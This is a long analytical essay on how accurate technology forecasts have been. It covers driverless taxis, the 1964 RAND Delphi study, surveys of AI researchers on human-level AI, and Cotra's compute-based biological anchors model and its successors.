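Waymo operates in 15 American cities and lists 15 more as next (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). The research firm Sacra estimated Waymo's service in early November at more than 500,000 trips a week with about 4,000 cars, or around 18 trips per car per day. Baidu and other Chinese companies also run driverless taxis in several cities.

Waymo's ride numbers show how growth curves can mislead even after a technology works. Weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* projected from this trend that Waymo would reach a million a week by early 2026. The actual figure in February 2026 was just over 400,000. By November 2026 the same curve would have reached about 3.6 million, roughly seven times the actual number.

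The service also costs a lot to run. Other Bets, the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. Hubbard reports that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles that quarter without a passenger. Remote workers helped stopped cars 161,824 times, about once every 200 miles or four times per hundred rides. The taxis still rely on people, though needing help doesn't mean a crash was likely. Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year.

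IIHS found that over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars were in 64 crashes serious enough that a person would normally have reported them to the police. That is one per 780,000 miles, and 68% fewer than human drivers had over the same distance in the same places. By this measure, Waymo had passed 526,000 miles per crash by about the date that the disengagement trend gave. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

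In Waymo's own comparison, which runs to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, close to the 81% that IIHS found. Waymo's cars were in about three crashes with a serious injury or death, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo chose the benchmarks, but it publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. Critics note that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). IIHS couldn't calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

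### Stalled, late or arrived in places?

Driverless taxis in a mapped city arrived three years after the date by which Brin said everyone would have a self-driving car. The deployment that Foxx and Zimmer forecast has happened only in some places. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and Waymo's total mileage to date is about 0.01% of that. This record shows late and partial progress rather than a stall, and a car that can go anywhere should be recorded as "not yet."

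Benchmark-based methods forecast capability, and by that standard self-driving cars have arrived. The disengagement trend pointed to "soon," so this case weakens the usual list of three false forecasts. In the first section's invented examples, method A predicted "soon" for 60% of stalled technologies and method B for 10%, so three false forecasts out of three are 216 times as likely from A as from B. If only the fusion and supersonic airliner forecasts were false, the ratio is 36. That is still strong evidence that the method is a poor one, but counting self-driving cars as a third failure makes the evidence look six times as strong as it is.

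The case remains good evidence against trusting insiders' deployment dates, which were also wrong for Concorde. Someone would score the case as a failure if they took the executives' promises as the expert forecast, but as a success if they extended the test data.

### Do AI agents face the same slow climb?

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and testing a program, with little supervision. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software team from 2017 to 2022, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents face the same problem as self-driving cars. He called it a "march of nines," in which each added nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work.

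Each extra nine of reliability means a tenth as many failures, or 3.3 doublings of the distance between them. At Waymo's pace from 2015 to 2018, that takes about three years, or six if we leave out the jump in 2016. Long tasks add to the difficulty because every step has to go right. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of finishing a hundred steps without an error. At 99.9% per step, the chance is 90%.

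The main reply is that most work isn't like driving. A collision can't be undone, but a programmer can run the tests, discard a bad attempt and ask for another. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, the tests catch every failure and the attempts are independent, then three tries succeed 99.9% of the time. This is why METR's headline time horizon can use a 50% success rate, which would be far too low for a car. Patel raised a version of this point in the interview, and Karpathy answered that serious software does resemble driving, because one mistake can leak the personal data of millions of people.

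Retrying helps less when the checks are weak or when the agent fails for the same reason each time. If the tests miss a tenth of the failures, about 1% of the accepted work is wrong however many times the agent tries. So agents should become useful early in work that people can check easily and undo, and much later where mistakes are serious and hard to notice, as when an agent moves money or changes a patient's prescription without anyone looking.

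Waymo's cars carry passengers safely although they need help from remote workers every 200 miles or so, because they can usually stop and wait for it. This suggests that an AI agent that recognizes when it is stuck could do paid work long before it could be left alone. How widely companies use it would then depend on the cost of the people who answer its questions.

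## Expert surveys that asked about many technologies at once

To measure how often experts' predictions come true, we need more than a list of failed ones; we need a survey in which the same experts predicted dates for many developments before anyone knew which would succeed. Researchers have run such surveys since the 1960s, first about technology in general and later about AI.

### The RAND study of 1964

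Gordon and Helmer (1964) describe an early large trial of the Delphi method in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*. They approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, 42 worked or consulted for RAND. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with around 15 replies per round.

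The science panel began by listing 49 inventions that the world needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. In the second round, each expert spread probabilities for each item over a series of future periods. From these, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave an item a 50% chance of happening, and took the median of those years. In the third round, they told the panel where it broadly agreed, and asked people with unusual views on the unsettled items for their reasons. In the last round, they circulated the majority opinion with the minority's reasons and asked for dates again.

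The experts' answers usually moved closer together over successive rounds. On the correction of hereditary defects by changing genes, the middle half of the answers ran from 1982 to 2033 in the second round and from 1990 to 2010 in the last. Over all the repeated questions, the final spread was typically five-eighths of the original. Closer agreement doesn't mean the forecasts were accurate, and some of it came from clearer questions. Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel when computers would become the most significant intelligence on Earth, and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never." They then asked about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and the median answer was 1995. In the last round they explained that the machine only had to answer the printed questions, and the median moved to 1990.

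### Scoring the RAND forecasts

Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, looked back at the study for RAND and gave examples of hits and misses, but no count. The table below scores 17 developments for which Gordon and Helmer printed a median date no later than 2026. "On time" means within five years before or after that date. Two more items, reliable weather forecasts and automated decisions in management, are too vague to score.

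| Development | Median date | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | Soviet test succeeded in 1968 | On time |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | Intelsat network, 1969 | On time |
| Astronauts inspect satellites in orbit | 1970 | Gemini 10, 1966 | On time |
| Simple, cheap, effective contraception | 1970 | The pill, widely used by the late 1960s | On time |
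| Synthetic materials for ultra-light construction | 1971 | Carbon fibre and Kevlar, around 1970 | On time |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | Nearly, in busy US airspace, 2020 | Late |
| Widely accepted drugs that change personality | 1983 | Prozac, 1988 | On time |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power plant | Not yet |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Mid-2020s | Late |
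| Control of regional weather | 1990 | Only modest cloud seeding | Not yet |
| Rocket propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | None | Not yet |
| General immunization against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Only separate vaccines | Not yet |
| Commercial rocket flights between places on Earth | 2000 | None | Not yet |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | French doctors treated an immune disorder, 2000 | On time |
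| Brain-computer link that extends intelligence | 2010 or 2020, depending on the panel | Implants help paralysed people use computers | Not yet |
| Intelligent animals bred for simple labour | 2020 | None | Not yet |
| International guarantee of a basic living for everyone | 2024 | None | Not yet |

Of the 17 developments, seven arrived on time, two arrived late, and eight haven't arrived. None came more than five years early. The scores depend on some generous readings, such as counting Prozac as a drug that changes personality. Gordon and Helmer printed most of these dates because the developments might have military uses, so the 17 aren't a random sample of what the panels forecast.

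All five developments that the panels expected by 1971 arrived on time, but only two of the twelve they expected later did. Most of the early ones were already under way. The Telstar satellite had relayed television across the Atlantic in 1962, and American doctors had been prescribing the pill since 1960. The panels were good at judging when projects in progress would finish, but much worse at predicting when people would achieve things that nobody yet knew how to do.

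The panels were also overconfident. Gordon and Helmer asked three of them for the year by which they were 90% confident each event would happen. That year was typically 1.8 times as far from the survey date as the year they gave a 50% chance. The 50% estimate for fusion was 22 years away, so the ratio gives 90% confidence by about 2004. The 90% dates calculated this way have passed for 12 of the 17 developments, and six of those 12 did not happen in time. If the confidence had been justified, only about one in ten would have been late.

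The dates still helped separate the developments that have arrived by now from those that haven't. Nine of the 17 have arrived, and eight of those had median dates within 30 years of the study. So did four of the eight that haven't arrived. A median date within 30 years therefore has a likelihood ratio of 8/9 divided by 4/8, or about 1.8, which would raise a 50% probability of arrival by now to 64%. Seven of the nine arrivals had median dates within 20 years, and none of the other developments did. The sample is too small to estimate the true ratio, but it suggests that experts can rank technologies by difficulty better than they can date them.

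The space panel's median date for commercial rocket flights was 2000, but at least a quarter of its members thought such flights would never happen. For fusion, the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2000, so there was no large group of doubters. The panel that forecast fusion was as wrong as the scientists who ran fusion programmes, although most of its members had no stake in fusion.

The population panel made the opposite mistake. It forecast 5.1 billion people in 2000, when there were about 6.1 billion. It also forecast around 8 billion in 2100, but the world passed that figure in 2022. The panel had deliberately forecast less growth than the historical trend implied because it expected birth control to spread. Growth did slow, but later than the panel expected.

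### Other forecasts from the 1960s

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations likely by 2000. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the forecasts. The grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2017) reports that about 45% came true. Hines, another futurist, thought this sounded low and regraded the list, finding that 49% came true and another 25% were close. Many of the forecasts were vague, and Kahn and Wiener didn't make it entirely clear how far they meant them as predictions, but an error this large is hard to explain by vague wording.

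*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) describes how researchers went back to the participants in a 1969 Delphi study eight years later. The forecasts had proved too optimistic, and many participants were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Old predictions about AI

AI forecasters have a reputation for the same kind of optimism. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when it was made, and experts' dates were much like non-experts'. They concluded that such predictions reflected little expertise.

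Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the history for Open Philanthropy in 2016, agreed that AI researchers were too optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, but thought that people now exaggerate that optimism. The famous quotations came from a few prominent researchers. After 1973 few experts said to expect human-level AI soon, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

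The one early survey supports Muehlhauser. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled people in 1973, and most thought human-level AI was at least 50 years away, in 2023 or later. The quotations alone would suggest that the field expected success by 1985.

### When AI researchers expect human-level AI

Modern surveys ask for the year by which AI has an even chance of reaching human level. Definitions of human level vary a little, but most cover all or nearly all the tasks that people do.

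| Asked in | Respondents | Even chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2013 | Several groups of AI specialists | 2040–2050 | About 27 to 38 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | AI researchers | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | About 740 AI researchers | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | 2047 | 24 |

The first row comes from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Its sample included people at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who gave the earliest dates. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, which went to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences the year before and had a response rate of 21%. The 2019 survey appears in a 2022 paper called *Forecasting AI Progress*, which is also the title of the research agenda. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of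 AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which covered six publication venues and had a response rate of 15%. In that survey, researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest, so the wider sample doesn't explain the earlier date.

The researchers' median date for human-level AI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so the expected wait shortened by about a year each year, as it should when people have a definite date in mind. This doesn't quite fit Platt's law, the joke that human-level AI is always 30 years away. The median then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. It was reasonable for the researchers to respond to these events, but their 2022 median was a poor guide to what they would think a year later.

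### A gap of decades from rewording

The same surveys usually asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but they asked some researchers about every occupation instead. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two questions seem to describe the same event, and the forecast dates ought to be close.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
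| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues don't know why this happens. People given the occupation question began by estimating when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers would be automated, and then had to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some may also have been thinking of physical work, or of how long employers would take to adopt the machines, although they were asked to ignore adoption.

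A smaller change to the question also moved the predicted date. Half of the researchers gave the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching human level. The other half gave the chance that it would do so within 10, 20 or 40 years, and Grace and colleagues calculated the year from those answers. In 2023, human-level AI was 17 years away by the direct answers and 34 years away by the calculated ones.

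The gap between the answers to the two wordings will make the surveys hard to backtest. If human-level AI arrives in 2050, the researchers will have been off by three years on one question and by 66 on the other. Neither date is much use for planning unless there is a reason to prefer one wording.

### Scoring the milestones

The surveys also asked when AI would pass specific milestones, and some of these can already be scored. Alexander checked 32 of them in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 2016 respondents did well, with six milestones arriving before their median date, six running late, and the forecast for writing a high-school history essay exactly right. The early ones included transcribing speech and writing simple Python code, and the late ones included folding laundry and beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds.

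The 2022 survey asked a mostly new group the same questions. By the following year, nine milestones had arrived earlier than the median forecast, and none had arrived on time or late. Respondents would have given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. They predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although an AI had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

But this count is lopsided because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so in 2023 a milestone could be early but not yet late. The dates by which respondents gave each milestone a 10% chance are better evidence. If those odds had been right, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before their 10% dates, and eight did so within a year. But the respondents may have made one large mistake about language models rather than eight separate ones, because ChatGPT passed five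 milestones at once.

Three years later, mathematics provides the clearest misses.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Within ten years | 2025 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | 2026 at the latest |
| Solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Not asked | Not asked | 2050 | 2026 |

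The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions for which an American foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Researchers in the 2023 survey had expected this kind of result to take 27 years, longer than any of the other 38 tasks, and it took three. The 2016 forecast for publishable theorems was at least 40 years too late.

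One reason may be that mathematics suits machines even though people find it hard, because a computer can check a proof and an AI system can keep retrying, as it can with software. The researchers seem to have ranked the tasks partly by how hard people find them. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected the milestones and the order in which AI reached them. The respondents did worse in this respect than the RAND panels, because the things those panels expected earliest did arrive.

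The 2016 respondents gave an even chance that machines could drive trucks better and more cheaply than people by 2027, so that forecast isn't due yet. The American company Aurora began hauling freight in Texas with self-driving trucks in 2025. But as with driverless taxis, trucks that can drive certain routes are still some way from doing a truck driver's whole job, so in 2027 the forecast will probably count as a hit only if it is judged leniently.

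### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives more recent dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its regular panel about AGI, which it defined more carefully than the earlier surveys had. The panel includes AI scientists, executives, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions).

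The survey defines AGI as a commercially sold system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the human labour. The panelists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The experts and superforecasters both put the probability at 80%. The median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

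Those years assume that AGI arrives this century, so they are earlier than the year by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not. With an 80% chance that it arrives this century, an overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5%. The experts gave a conditional chance of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so 62.5% falls at about 2057. This treats the medians as one person's opinion, which is only roughly right, but by this estimate the headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" is about seven years too early.

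The same panel forecast the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The starting point was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts had expected progress of this size to take about eight months, but it took less than three weeks.

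Past forecasting errors don't show whether the date of 2050 is too early or too late. The RAND panels, Kahn and Wiener expected most long-range developments too soon, and many of those developments needed new hardware, large budgets or political agreement. Since 2016, AI researchers have expected progress too late in mathematics and language, and too soon in laundry and some video games. The institute's definition leaves out physical work, which suggests that 2050 may be too late. But it also requires success in every non-physical occupation, including those where results are hard to check, and difficulty in just one would be enough to delay the date.

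## Compute-based forecasts of AI

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an input-based forecast in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). She used the human brain and its evolution as guides to estimate how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" AI system, and then estimated when someone could afford that much. Her median date was about 2050. She defined a transformative system as one that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, if people used it wherever it was profitable.

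### How the recipe works

Researchers count compute in FLOP, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them. To estimate what a transformative system would need, Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per second of thinking × seconds per learning example × number of examples

She estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and allowed ten times as much for an artificial network because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder than a brain. The number of training examples depends on the network's size, which she put at about 3 × 10¹⁴ adjustable values, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

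Cotra called the length of a training example her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought that anything from a second to several years was plausible. A system learning to finish sentences can be graded within a second, while a system learning to run research projects might work for months before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. If training takes 10¹⁵ examples, which is roughly what Cotra's figures imply, the total is 10³¹ FLOP at one second per example and 10³⁸ FLOP at four months per example.

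She therefore spread her probability over six estimates, or anchors, with the most weight on the three that use this formula.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median need with 2020 algorithms | Need halves every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes as much compute as a brain uses while growing up | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years |
| Short horizon | The formula, with short examples | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years |
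| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years |
| Medium horizon | The formula, with medium-length examples | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| Long horizon | The formula, with examples of months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years |
| Evolution | Training takes as much compute as all animals' brains used during evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years |

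The last column is her allowance for better algorithms. She capped the total gain from them, with caps ranging from 100-fold for the lifetime anchor to 100,000-fold for evolution. To estimate how much compute would be available, she expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion by 2025. After that, spending would double every 2.5 years, up to a limit of 1% of the output of the largest economy, while chips kept getting cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), she estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

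### Earlier forecasts based on the brain

Others had already predicted when AI would arrive by comparing computers with brains. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹³ calculations a second, and expected supercomputers to match it by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed early, and in 2008 an IBM machine passed 10¹⁵ calculations a second, a hundred times what Moravec thought necessary, but nobody had human-level AI in 2010.

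In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander attributes the forecasting error to the fact that training an AI system takes far more compute than running it. A machine that does 10¹³ calculations a second does about 3 × 10²⁰ in a year, so it would need more than 300 years to train GPT-3.

Alan Turing had made a similar forecast in 1950, based on memory instead of speed. He expected that by about 2000, computers with 10⁹ bits of memory would fool 30% of judges in a five-minute typed conversation. Ordinary computers had about that much memory in 2000, but programs took more than a decade longer to fool that many judges. In 1961, Stine likewise used a count of circuits to predict when the hardware would exist, but did not explain how the machine would learn.

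In a December 2021 dialogue quoted in Alexander's 2022 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such estimates had never worked and never would. He predicted that two years before the end of the world, someone would publish another one showing AGI to be 30 years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away when she published it.

In the dialogue, a character who speaks for Open Philanthropy objects that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050. If so, it doesn't follow Platt's law. But a commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found a problem with this objection, and Alexander passed it on in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated how much worse existing algorithms were than the brain partly by comparing other technologies with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons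 would have given much the same result 20 years earlier or later, even though algorithms improve a great deal over 20 years. By her own halving times, 20 years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A forecaster using the same comparisons in 2000 would therefore have reached a date several years earlier than hers.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report didn't make. He also argued, in the Cold Takes post *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, that people should treat the report's result as a bound. If a wasteful method would work with a certain amount of compute, AI should arrive by about the time that amount becomes affordable, and a more efficient method would only make it arrive sooner.

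Treating a compute estimate as an upper bound is reasonable, but only if the stated amount really is enough. Moravec thought 10¹³ calculations a second was enough, so his date would have been wrong even as an upper bound. Cotra's bound is much safer because it counts training and includes very large estimates. The earlier failures are therefore weaker evidence against her report than the objection "it's never worked" implies. They still show that a forecaster can predict hardware progress correctly and leave out training, which takes the most computation.

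### Birds, engines and the date of the first flight

Some sceptics argue that nobody can forecast AI from compute because nobody understands the brain. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, answered them in 2021 by comparing brains with birds. In 1900 nobody fully understood how birds stay up, steer and use so little energy, and someone could have concluded from this that powered flight was far off. But engineers needed an engine with enough power for its weight, not a copy of a bird, and a forecaster could have followed the progress of engines without understanding birds.

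The petrol engine that Gottlieb Daimler built in 1885 weighed more than 200 pounds per horsepower, and the engine of the 1901 Mercedes weighed about 15, so power per pound doubled roughly every four years. The Wright brothers calculated that they needed at least eight horsepower from an engine of no more than 200 pounds, or 25 pounds per horsepower. On this trend, petrol engines reached that level around 1898, and the Wrights flew in December 1903. A forecast of powered flight based on engine power would therefore have been about five years early, which is good for an input-based forecast.

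The Wrights' rivals had better engines, though. Hiram Maxim's steam-powered machine of 1894 weighed about 8,000 pounds and had 360 horsepower, nearly three times as much power for its weight as the Wrights' aircraft with its pilot. It briefly lifted off its track, but Maxim had no way to control it in the air. Samuel Langley's aircraft, whose engine had four times the power of the Wrights' for about the same weight, fell into the Potomac River nine days before the Wrights flew. So engine power determined the earliest date flight was possible, but the Wrights were first because they had spent several years learning to control gliders.

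The figure of 25 pounds per horsepower also depended on the Wrights' own experiments with gliders and a wind tunnel between 1900 and 1902. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to guess it. The other technologies differ in how well anyone knew the amount needed:

| Technology | Resource | Was the amount needed known? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Engine power per pound | Yes, shortly before the first flight | Flight came about five years after petrol engines were good enough |
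| Mach 2 airliner | Engine thrust | Roughly | About ten years later than thrust alone implied, partly because of the need for endurance |
| Fusion power | Triple product, and money to reach it | The triple product was known, the money wasn't | Governments didn't fund the machines |
| Self-driving cars | Test miles and onboard computing | No | Taxi services opened with far fewer miles than the estimates, while Tesla kept needing faster computers |
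| Transformative AI | Training compute | No | Not yet |

A forecaster of flight who was wrong about the engine by a factor of two would have been wrong about the date by about four years. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, or 13 factors of ten. At the growth rate she expected, each factor of ten takes about 1.8 years, so the whole range covers about 23 years. Averaging the anchors produces a single date but doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how much compute is needed.

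The formula also gives a date for almost any goal, which is how an input-based method can prove too much. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Alexander recalls the blogger Nostalgebraist's complaint that Cotra's model was just an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. If it does, someone can eventually afford enough computing even to rerun animal evolution. If affordable computing grows exponentially at the rate Cotra expected, a goal that needs a trillion times more of it arrives only about 22 years later. She partly guarded against this problem by limiting spending, chip efficiency and algorithmic gains in her model, which is one reason she left about a 20% chance that transformative AI wouldn't come by 2100.

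### What happened to effective compute after 2020

Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a company uses twice as much compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy. It starts from the same inputs but adds feedback, with AI systems speeding up work on chips and algorithms as they take over parts of research, and investors responding by spending more. Davidson's best guess was that a system able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do 20% of them. The model's median time to cross that gap was only three years. According to Alexander, these changes moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

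Alexander then compared what Cotra and Davidson expected with measurements by Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became per year. The expected figure for compute is the total divided by the figure for algorithms.

| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Gain from better algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
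| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

We can use the formula from the first section to see how much each error matters. Alexander puts the distance from GPT-3 to AGI in Cotra's model at about twelve factors of ten, which we can count from 2020.

| Growth in effective compute | Times per year | Years to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | 3.6 | 22 | 2042 |
| Correcting compute only | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
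| Correcting algorithms only | 8.3 | 13 | 2033 |
| Correcting both | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

The first date is ten years earlier than Cotra's median because the formula keeps growth constant, while she expected spending to rise more slowly after 2025. The rows still show that correcting the algorithms alone moves the date by nine years, and correcting the compute as well moves it by only one more.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Between 2012 and 2019 the amount fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, with a halving about every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image recognition, but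 that nobody could yet do that for transformative AI.

According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Algorithms improve slowly on easy tasks that many people have already worked on and quickly on the hardest tasks. Even if Cotra had kept the 16-month halving time, the formula would have given about 2038. A threefold gain per year halves the compute needed every seven or eight months. Hernandez and Brown reported gains that fast outside image recognition. In machine translation, for example, the Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute, a halving about every six months. Cotra based her estimate on the slower image-recognition figure.

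The faster growth also conflicts with her caps on algorithmic progress. At a threefold gain per year, algorithms reach a 1,000-fold cap in a little over six years, so in 2026 they would have reached the cap she set for the medium-horizon anchor. Anyone who corrects the growth rate also has to decide how much further algorithms can improve, and there is little evidence about that.

The lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP now looks too low. If effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would have reached about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2026. The world economy isn't growing at 20% a year, so that amount evidently wasn't enough to produce such growth.

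### Where the date of 2030 comes from

In 2025 John Crox re-ran Davidson's model with newer data and got a date of about 2030 for AI able to do all economic tasks. Alexander presents this as the result of putting in Epoch's growth rates. But Crox made two changes, and reported their effects separately:

| Version of Davidson's model | Date for full automation |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 2040 |
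| Faster growth in effective compute | Late 2034 |
| Lower estimate of the compute needed | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

Crox then assumed that growth would slow as training runs became too expensive. Depending on the assumptions, the date ranged from 2026 to 2035, with an average of 2030.

The estimate of the compute needed fell from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's curve to work out how much more compute the remaining tasks would take. He called this the more debatable of the two changes and said the 2.5% was hard to base on data. If the systems of 2024 could do only 1% of the tasks, and the remaining tasks were harder than Davidson thought, the estimate would rise to about 10³⁵ FLOP. The growth rate accounts for about half of the move to 2030, and the rest depends on a judgment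 about how good AI already was.

### Was one parameter wrong, or were too many free?

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's reasoning had held up very well and that one bad estimate had made her forecast date about twenty years too late. AI did improve mainly through increases in effective compute, and the huge spending on data centres came roughly as she had forecast.

Cotra forecast AI training spending much more accurately than the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares their estimates of some of her inputs with her own. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, while she forecast $1 billion for 2025. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. Cotra's forecast was 2.5 times that estimate, and the superforecasters'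 was about one-eleventh of it.

It is too early to say that Cotra's date was twenty years too late, since neither AGI nor transformative AI has arrived, though we can already score her inputs. Alexander is comparing her median with what people now expect, and he concedes in a comment that calling the forecast wrong is a judgment call. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050 for AGI if it comes this century, which is very close to Cotra's date.

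A commenter on Alexander's article suggested that social pressure had settled Cotra's answer in advance, and that if her figure for algorithmic progress had been right, she might have adjusted something else to keep a respectable date. Alexander replied that she could not have adjusted much, because only one suitable study of algorithms existed and most of her other inputs turned out about right. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in 2022, she listed about five changes to the model, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. The commenter concluded that a reasonable person could have reached an earlier date in 2020.

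Other evidence also shows that the model allows a wide range of answers. Kokotajlo recalls that soon after Cotra's spreadsheet came out, he changed each input to the value he thought more plausible and got a median of about 2030. Cotra's own alternative settings also produce very different forecasts. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as 2% with her conservative settings, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with her aggressive ones.

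A method that can produce both 2030 and 2050 doesn't tell us which date to believe. But Cotra wrote down a value for every input in 2020, so each one can be checked, and the algorithm figure turned out to be wrong. A forecaster who adjusts the inputs afterward until the date looks right leaves no earlier predictions to check. Progress up to 2025 can't test the re-runs that give 2030 either, because their makers already knew about it. Those forecasts will need to be tested against data from the late 2020s.

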